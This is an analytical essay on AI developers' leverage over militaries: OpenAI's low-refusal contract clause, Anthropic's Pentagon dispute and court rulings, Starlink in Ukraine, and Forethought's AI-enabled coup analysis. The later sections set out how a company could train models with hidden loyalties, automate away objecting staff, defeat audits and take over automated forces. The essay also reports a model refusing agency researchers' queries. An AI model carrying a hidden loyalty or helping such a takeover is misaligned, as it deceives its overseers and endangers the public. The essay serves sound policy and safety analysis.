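The most disputed passage, in a contract amendment labelled P00003, calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline a military user's request. An ordinary chatbot might refuse to discuss how to destroy a bridge, even with an army engineer who needs to know. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document, dated 6 February 2026, accepting an expanded version of P00003.

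OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the document appears to be an earlier draft and that the Pentagon removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released pages is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

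On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company turned down a term its customer wanted, which is some evidence of bargaining power. If the released document is final, the company gave that power up, at least on paper. The amendment also predates OpenAI's classified agreement of 28 February by about three weeks, so it may not apply to classified work.

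Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon got some of what it wanted. In mid-February, Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. OpenAI has said that it doesn't supply "guardrails-off" models under its classified agreement. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a company could give the military a model that refuses less than the public version but still has a few firm prohibitions. Those prohibitions matter more for a company's military power than the overall refusal rate, because they might let it block an operation.

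### What the agencies do besides buying

Governments also test frontier models. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, runs voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409, a June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models too. In 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before release. OpenAI supports federal testing, possibly through CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

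Britain's AISI belongs to a civilian department, but its tests of models without safeguards require far more access than an ordinary customer has. The NCSC, which helped with one of these tests, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, so British intelligence has at least an indirect role.

Testing reduces a company's advantage over the state, because officials learn what its model can do before rivals or the public do. But testing gives officials little control if the company can decline to take part or can release the model regardless of the results.

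The Pentagon has been less open about its own testing. Jack Shanahan, who led its former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have plainly acknowledged working with the four companies to understand how they test their models. Anthropic has said the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it. Neither statement shows how thorough the tests are, which Warren also asks about in her letter.

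Intelligence agencies have an interest in protecting AI developers, since a foreign spy who stole a model's weights would get its capabilities without paying for the research. In 2024 the NSA and agencies from allied countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which includes advice on protecting weights. Developers also help governments with security. OpenAI has cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. An agency that helps to secure a laboratory may learn a great deal about its staff and systems, which would make an arms programme there harder to hide.

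The NSA is also a potential customer. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement doesn't cover the agency, which would need a separate contract, according to CDO Magazine (2026). OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI* mentions reports that the NSA was exploring using Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon had excluded the company. If those reports are right, the NSA's need for a strong cyber model outweighed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

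People also move between the companies and the security services. Caroline Zier, formerly deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, leads national security strategic initiatives at OpenAI. Joe Larson, another former Pentagon official, is a vice president there, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. Paul Nakasone, who directed the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. In 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer at the time.

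These appointments could increase the influence of either the companies or the state. A former official can tell a company what the Pentagon wants and whom to call, but may also bring habits and loyalties from a career in government. Executives who hold a commission have duties to the army as well as to their shareholders. In a serious dispute with the state, a company with many such people might find it harder to keep its plans secret or to count on its staff.

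### Who depends on whom for money

The 2025 awards are very small compared with the companies' revenue. A $200 million ceiling over two years averages at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue has reportedly passed $40 billion (Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic's has passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of more than $400 billion for 2025.

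| Company | Total revenue | Most the 2025 award could pay in a year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | over $40 billion | $100 million | under 0.25% |
| Anthropic | over $65 billion | $100 million | about 0.15% |
| Alphabet | over $400 billion | $100 million | under 0.03% |

These shares leave out undisclosed payments under later agreements and any sales through Palantir or cloud companies. But the missing sums would have to be very large to change the conclusion. To provide 5 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, the Pentagon would have to pay the company $2 billion a year, twenty times the maximum under the 2025 award. That is more than the combined 2025 defence revenue of Palantir ($903 million) and Anduril ($912 million), according to the Brennan Center for Justice.

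The Pentagon therefore cannot control a large AI company just by threatening to stop buying from it. Anthropic went public in November 2026, valued at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), months after losing its place in the Pentagon's classified work. Military work can even hurt a company's business. In the week of the May agreements, hundreds of Google employees urged the company to refuse classified work, partly because they would have no way of knowing about harmful uses.

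The awards are just as small for the Pentagon. All four together come to at most $400 million a year, about 0.04 per cent of US military spending in 2025. If either side depends on the other, it is for reasons other than these payments. The military may need a capability it can't build itself, and the company needs a government that lets it operate.

### Military weight or a controlled contractor

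The contracts probably give AI companies some military influence. Their engineers help design tools for intelligence and targeting, and the companies advise the Pentagon on the risks of what they sell. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that industry had become influential in shaping national security policy. A model can also affect decisions without anyone at the company giving an order. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told reporters in May that much of modern war involves people in command centres making complicated decisions from behind monitors. If they rely on a model to rank possible targets, its training affects which ones they consider first.

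At present, the evidence better supports seeing the companies as controlled contractors. The government chooses the missions, grants the clearances and approves the networks. Its officers decide when to use force, and none of the known contract terms lets a company order an attack. If a company stopped working with the military, the army would still have its drones. The Pentagon also wants to be able to change suppliers, and it listed preventing "vendor lock" among the aims of the May agreements.

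The two readings differ most over what happens when an officer wants something lawful that a company prohibits. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, which could allow it to block such a request. But an officer with access to several models can put the same request to another one. A company's prohibition therefore does little to constrain the officer unless the other suppliers share it or their models can't do the job. In 2026, several companies are close together at the frontier, so a gap in what their models can do rarely lasts long. It could last longer after AGI if one developer pulled well ahead.

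A larger lead might also make the contract terms matter more than they do now. A military with its own copy of the weights, permission to retrain the model and staff who know how could keep using the model, and perhaps keep improving it, after a break with the developer. It could then manage without the developer even if no other company had a comparable model. A military that only rents access through the company's filters would need the company's continuing consent. Companies have good commercial reasons to resist giving a military its own copy, because a model's weights are the most valuable thing they own.

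## How much leverage a supplier has: Starlink and Anthropic

A supplier has more leverage over a military the more the military would lose if the supplier withdrew, and the longer it would take to replace the supplier. The state can reduce that leverage if it could retaliate against the supplier, and the effect is larger the more harm it could do. A supplier can also withdraw only partly, for example by continuing to serve an army but blocking one region or one kind of use.

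The harm to an army from losing a product depends on the initial loss of effectiveness multiplied by the time needed to replace the product. Suppose an army would lose 20 per cent of its effectiveness without a product and could phase in a full replacement at a steady rate over six months. Its average loss would be 10 per cent, so it would lose the equivalent of 0.6 months at full strength. If the initial loss were 40 per cent and the replacement took two years, the total would be 4.8 months, eight times as much. Nobody can measure an army's effectiveness this precisely, but the example shows why even an important product gives its maker little leverage if a rival's product can soon replace it.

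The prospect of government retaliation affects whether a company would carry out its threat. A company that an army badly needs may still have no leverage if the government could put it out of business the next day.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink provides internet access through thousands of small satellites in low orbit. A terminal on the ground connects to whichever satellite is overhead, and the satellite relays the traffic. SpaceX decides which terminals may connect, and it can switch coverage on or off in small areas.

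Ukraine began using Starlink in February 2022, days after a Russian cyber attack disabled modems on Viasat's satellite network. By mid-2023 the army, hospitals, businesses and aid groups there were using more than 42,000 terminals, according to the New York Times' *Elon Musk's Unmatched Power in the Stars* (2023). Soldiers use the terminals to send live drone video to headquarters and artillery crews, and to stay in contact where Russia has destroyed or jammed other links.

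Russian troops lost access to Starlink in February 2026, and the effects gave some idea of how much an army can depend on it. The troops had been using smuggled terminals and had begun fitting them to attack drones. Ukraine drew up a list of approved terminals and SpaceX cut off the rest. Ukrainian officials reported that Russian command broke down in places. AFP, using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, calculated that Ukraine then retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, its fastest advance since 2023. The cutoff may not have been the only cause of the advance, and the Russian army kept fighting. Ukraine relies on Starlink more heavily, so a cutoff would presumably hurt it more.

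SpaceX has also limited Ukraine's own coverage. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that in September 2022 Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea, so Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol, the fleet's base, because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to switch the service on.

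In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said troops then failed to surround a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

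Isaacson and Musk now agree that Musk declined to support an attack on a navy, which is probably the closest any technology executive has come to deciding whether a state could use force. The Kherson account is less certain, because it rests on anonymous sources and SpaceX disputes it. If it is true, it is worse than the naval refusal, because an army can plan around a service it never had but not around one that disappears during an advance.

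Contracts have since moved some of the control to governments. In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which it said would cost almost $400 million for the following year, according to CNN. Musk dropped the request soon after it became public, but in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine. The New York Times reported that one deal let the Pentagon decide where 400 to 500 new terminals worked, a power Musk had exercised over Crimea. Those terminals were only about 1 per cent of the total in Ukraine.

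Starlink still has few substitutes. In March 2025 Musk wrote of the Ukrainian army that "their entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and added that he never would. Poland's foreign minister, whose government was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, said Poland would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. The main alternative, the French company Eutelsat's OneWeb network, had about 650 satellites, while Starlink had at least 7,000. Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine at the time, and its chief executive acknowledged that it couldn't replace Starlink's full capacity there. The European Union doesn't expect its own network, IRIS², to be ready until around 2030. More money can't shorten the wait by much, because building and launching satellites takes time. OneWeb turned to SpaceX for launches after losing access to Russian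 rockets in 2022.

Ukraine has almost no way to punish SpaceX, while the United States has several because it licenses the company's launches and radio frequencies and is one of its largest customers. But the United States also depends on SpaceX. When President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts in June 2025, Musk said he would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relies on to send crews to the space station, then withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

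The US government may also be able to use SpaceX's leverage. In February 2025, Reuters reported that US negotiators pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off its access to Starlink. Musk denied the report.

SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so a government that punished the AI business would also have to consider the effect on launches and satellite communications. The combined company could supply both the model an army uses to plan an operation and the link that carries the plan to its drones, which would give it two ways to interrupt the operation. But the government would also have more to threaten. For example, a regulator could delay rocket launches to put pressure on the AI business.

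### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic supplied an AI model, Claude, which military and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. It had no satellites and ran no service of its own on the battlefield. Its dispute with the Pentagon was over the terms for using Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill targets without human oversight.

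The prohibitions caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both were in force, after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

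Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be an abuse. On weapons, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Better models would strengthen his objection to surveillance, though they could eventually become reliable enough to remove his objection to autonomous weapons.

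The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do, and that a contractor shouldn't add its own. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic.

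### The threats and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would bar it from working with the department's partners and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

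Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later observed that these threats contradict each other, since a company can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it. The threats made more sense as bargaining, because the Pentagon was claiming that it could either do without Claude or take it. Three rival developers were negotiating their own terms at the time, as Axios reported, so the treatment of Anthropic was also a warning to them.

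Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. The Pentagon itself could keep using Claude for up to six months.

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially the most damaging. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from cloud companies that also serve the Pentagon, so the order, if applied literally, would have cut it off from the machines that run its models. The talks continued nonetheless. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, the Pentagon's Emil Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

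### Whether Anthropic sought a veto

Hegseth said Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The best evidence for this is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had offered to allow exceptions to one of their prohibitions, but only if officials called the company in real time to ask. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation.

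The court record weakens much of this. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Those terms were purely contractual, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which suggests he was not trying to control the department.

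But the offer of real-time exceptions is hard to defend. Although it was looser than a flat ban, and Anthropic may have meant it as a concession, it would have required an officer in a crisis to call a company for permission. A ban agreed in advance is much less troubling, because the officer knows about it and can have another product ready.

The Pentagon could use other companies' models, so Anthropic was refusing to take part in certain operations rather than preventing them. If Claude had been the only adequate model, the same contract terms would have come close to giving Anthropic the veto that Hegseth described.

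According to Freedom Bunker, Michael later said on CNBC, on 20 November, that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court record, and there is no public explanation for the difference.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached conflicting results because the laws define such a risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

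| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation and related measures | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its contracts |

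Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but not to punish Anthropic for its views. By then the government had abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic could still access its models after the Pentagon installed them.

In April, at an early stage of the case, the appeals court had sided with the Pentagon and refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage AI procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk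 Label* reported that at the May hearing one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box" and another called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

In September the majority held that the law requires no bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms, and the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat. Lin had earlier considered what appears to be the same refusal incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

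Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The appeals ruling gives the Pentagon a stronger way to retaliate against any AI supplier. The majority accepted that the way a company trains a model can count as manipulation, even if the company can't alter the model afterwards. Every developer trains its models, so the Pentagon could in principle use this reasoning to exclude any of them. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same logic would apply to a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection.

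However, the surviving ban applies only to work on Pentagon contracts that contain it, so a defence contractor can still use Claude for unrelated work. The general boycott that Hegseth announced would have hurt Anthropic far more, and Lin's injunction blocks it.

The case was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed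 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon missed its own deadline for dropping Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported him as saying that Maven, the military's main intelligence platform, had switched "months ago". On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

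People familiar with the work, however, told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Both accounts could be partly true if Maven's main functions had moved off Claude while some units kept their old tools. Otherwise, Michael was wrong about the most important system.

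Claude was hard to remove because analysts had built their work around it. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* reports that they used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage, and that the data then went to Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets and draft one-page reports. Any replacement needed new testing to show that it worked as the military expected. Defense One (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon didn't know how widely its commands used Claude and had to ask them.

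Many users also didn't want to switch. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that staff and contractors thought Claude was better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others planned to return to Claude once the dispute was over. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that experienced users had learned where Claude tends to go wrong, and that after a switch they might keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

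Agencies that relied less on Claude dropped it almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Replacement models were already available, so the contrast suggests that the Pentagon spent most of its seven months rebuilding and retesting systems.

Seven months is still an imperfect measure of Anthropic's leverage, because the company never withdrew, so the Pentagon had Claude the whole time and could move slowly. If Anthropic had tried to withdraw, the copies already on military networks would have kept working, and the Pentagon would have lost only new versions and technical help. The Pentagon might then have replaced Claude sooner, particularly in the middle of a war.

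The dispute has also reduced every other supplier's leverage. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. He had already told Fortune (2026) in March that he wanted all the developers on the same terms because "I need redundancy". Refusing a request gives the customer a reason to find alternatives, so a supplier may be able to use its leverage only once.

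Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could evidently bear the loss, because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. So Anthropic was able to keep its two prohibitions and refuse the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses, but it could not make the Pentagon accept its terms.

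The exception was Mythos. In April, weeks after the ban, Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. In May, Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment". The government stopped using Anthropic for work its rivals could do, but returned to it for work that, for a time, they couldn't. This fits the leverage rule better than anything else in the dispute, although these agencies wanted Mythos to find and fix flaws, which Anthropic was glad to help with.

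### A running service and a licensed model

SpaceX had more leverage over Ukraine than Anthropic had over the Pentagon, mainly because SpaceX runs the Starlink service it sells. It can see where a terminal is and cut off its service within minutes. Anthropic handed over a finished model and could no longer see how it was used. SpaceX could therefore affect a battle already under way, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon affected which model the military would be using the following year.

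The difference was larger because Starlink was harder to replace quickly than Claude. The Pentagon replaced Claude with existing models in seven months. Ukraine had no adequate replacement for Starlink three years after the Crimea episode became foreseeable, and its allies would have had to launch thousands of satellites to provide one.

The customers also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the technology. Ukraine is a foreign country at war that can't regulate SpaceX, while the Pentagon could ban Anthropic from its contracts and threaten to compel it. If Ukraine rented an AI model over the internet, the developer might have about as much leverage as SpaceX has through Starlink. When SpaceX and the US government threatened each other in 2025, both backed down, which suggests that owning a service doesn't let a company defeat its own government either.

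Both companies used their leverage mainly to refuse certain military uses of their products. Musk would not help with an attack on the Russian fleet, and Amodei would not let the military use Claude for two purposes. Apart from SpaceX's request for payment, neither company is known to have demanded anything from a government in return for continued service. These cases show little military power if that means directing force, but Starlink is a fairly clear example if it includes the ability to prevent a particular attack.

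### If one company were far ahead

AGI could make a model much harder to replace. In 2026, the Pentagon needed seven months to replace one when rival models were ready to install. If the leading developer were a year ahead of everyone else, a military that lost access to its model would have to wait a year for an equivalent and then spend seven months installing it, for a total of 19 months. It would probably also lose more in each of those months, since by then it would be using AI for far more of its work.

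There are two reasons to expect a shorter gap. AI systems could rebuild and test military software much faster than people did in 2026, so installing a replacement might take weeks. The military could also use the second-best model in the meantime. If no other country had a better one, the military would lose an advantage but could survive the loss. If a rival power had a model as advanced as the one the military lost, the switch could mean losing a war, and the company would have the most leverage.

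Anthropic gave the Pentagon a copy of its model, but a company that far ahead could also refuse to do so and insist on running the model itself, as SpaceX runs Starlink. Governments would try to buy back some control, as the Pentagon did for a few hundred Starlink terminals in Ukraine, but a company with no competitor could refuse to sell it.

The main limit on this leverage is that the state would respond more forcefully as its dependence on the supplier grew. The Pentagon considered compelling Anthropic to cooperate in 2026 even though it had several other suppliers. It would have much more reason to do so if a war depended on a single company, and judges who were reluctant to interfere in AI procurement during the Iran war would probably be even more reluctant then. A leading developer could therefore expect to get its way on small matters, such as price or a few prohibited uses, but a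 large demand would risk a government takeover unless the company could act first or had allies in the government.

Smaller countries would be in a weaker position. Some American allies already use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, and most have no frontier developer of their own. Like Ukraine with Starlink, they could lose a service their armies depend on and have no way to punish the company that withdrew it. But the company might not be free to decide, because its home government could order it to keep the service running or cut it off.

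## Taking control of a state's automated forces

A supplier can prevent an attack by cutting off an army, but to order one, its leaders would need the army's machines to obey them. The most detailed account of how this might happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a government, including that of an established democracy. Much of the argument depends on how fast AI might improve, which has been the focus of Davidson's research, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

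The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and other skills useful for taking power, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. AI could qualify as AGI without being this capable, so such AI might not exist until well into the five-year period.

### Why coups have needed people

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today has to persuade some soldiers to take part and the rest not to intervene. Both are very difficult in a mature democracy, because soldiers are loyal to its institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A new ruler also needs civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep working.

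A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. Forethought cites three examples from a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: about 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because stronger forces stood aside out of fear, confusion or sympathy. A small force can take a capital this way, but it can keep power only if no stronger force opposes it. Gabon is an odd example, since French troops put its president back in office within two days.

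Robots and drones, unlike human soldiers, don't have to be persuaded to join a coup. If they replaced a large part of an army, whoever they obeyed could use some of them to seize the government and order others not to intervene. AI could then replace the officials and workers who might otherwise have refused to cooperate.

### The three risk factors

*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. In an army, this mainly helps a head of state or a senior officer. Forethought imagines a president who, during a crisis, insists that new military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority. A company's chief executive has no such authority over an army, but does have authority over the company's workforce, and could replace its engineers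 with AI that carries out any legal instruction.

A system with a *hidden loyalty*, which Forethought calls a "secret loyalty", appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. Company leaders are best placed to create one because they control how models are trained. Doing so might not be illegal, which is one reason Forethought wants rules against it that go further than telling AI to obey the law.

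*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. Forethought expects rising costs, faster research and perhaps government-led mergers to reduce the number of leading developers. Each developer may then withhold its most dangerous models from the public and most of its staff, but not from its chief executive. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that a company could accumulate power undetected in this way. It finds almost no governance of the models that companies use only internally.

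| Risk factor | Company leader | Head of state | Military officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Over the company's own AI workforce | Over the armed forces and civil service | Over forces already under the officer's command |
| Hidden loyalty | Best placed, because the company trains the models | Would need help inside a developer | Would need help inside a developer |
| Exclusive access | To models the company keeps in-house | Mainly if the government runs or controls the leading developer | Perhaps through a secret military programme |

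A company leader could also hack an army's machines or build a new force. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, treats building a private force as a separate threat from subverting an existing army. Hacking would work best if one developer's AI had designed most of the machines, since they might then share the same flaws. But an attacker would have to take over or disable many defended systems almost simultaneously, which is much harder than breaking into AISI's simulated networks. In Forethought's hacking scenario, the culprit is a president, who already has the authority to declare martial law.

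### From the laboratory to the army

Hidden loyalty is the route that depends most on being a developer. It would begin inside the company, long before the army bought anything.

The company would first automate its research, leaving few insiders who could object. Training a frontier model currently takes many engineers, and any of them might refuse to make it secretly loyal or might tell a journalist about the plan. Hundreds of Google employees protested in 2026 merely because their company was taking on classified work. Forethought expects developers to automate AI research anyway, because faster research is so valuable. The chief executive could then tell the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors.

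Those models would next have to reach the army, and for that the company would need *a large lead*. If its AI were far better than anyone else's, arms manufacturers would have to use it to design their weapons or lose orders to competitors that did, so the company wouldn't need to make weapons itself. A lead of a few months could be enough if AI progress sped up sharply. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone produces as much AI progress as the previous three years.

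*Auditing would also have to fail*, both at the company and when the army tested the systems it bought. A large lead makes failure more likely, because the company might be the only organisation with enough expertise to examine its own models.

Finally, the army would need *extensive automation*, with enough autonomous weapons to overcome or deter the troops who stayed loyal to the government. Until then, AI systems with hidden loyalties could sabotage equipment or give bad advice, but they couldn't seize the capital by force.

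A large lead weakens auditing and probably speeds up military automation, so these conditions are more likely to occur together than if they were independent. But they would all have to be met within five years, and in the right order. Weapons that the army bought before the company planted the loyalty wouldn't have it, at least until someone updated their software.

The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at 10 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 1.7 per cent for any five-year period. The risk would presumably be much higher than average after AGI, but the estimate also includes coups by presidents and generals, so the risk from company leaders alone must be lower than the total.

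### How much AI labour a company could use

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading developer could run AI equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. The estimate assumes that AI will get as much done with a given amount of computing as the human brain does. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. AI can work 8,760 hours a year, while an average American works about 1,800, so each copy counts as nearly five people.

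Both ends of the range imply that the company has about 10²³ operations a second in total. The last column below shows the result if it could spare only 1 per cent of that for a secret project and needed the rest for customers and research.

| Computing needed per copy (operations a second) | Copies | Equivalent workers | Equivalent workers at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million | 50,000 |
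| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million | 5 million |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion | 500 million |

The total looks high for one company. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the company would need about 100 million of them. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 trillion, around four times what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. Newer chips do more for the same money, which makes the total conceivable by 2030. If the company had less computing power, the number of workers would fall in proportion.

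Forethought also claims that such a company could put more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the entire world does now, "by orders of magnitude". About 20 million people work full-time in research and development of every kind. The middle and top of the range support the claim, but the lowest estimate, 5 million workers, would equal only a quarter of today's research workforce if the company used all of them. However, a hidden loyalty needs far less labour than an arms race. Even 50,000 tireless expert workers would probably be more than enough, so the argument for this route holds at the lowest estimate. Military automation and the failure of every audit are harder conditions to meet.

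### Looking for hidden loyalties

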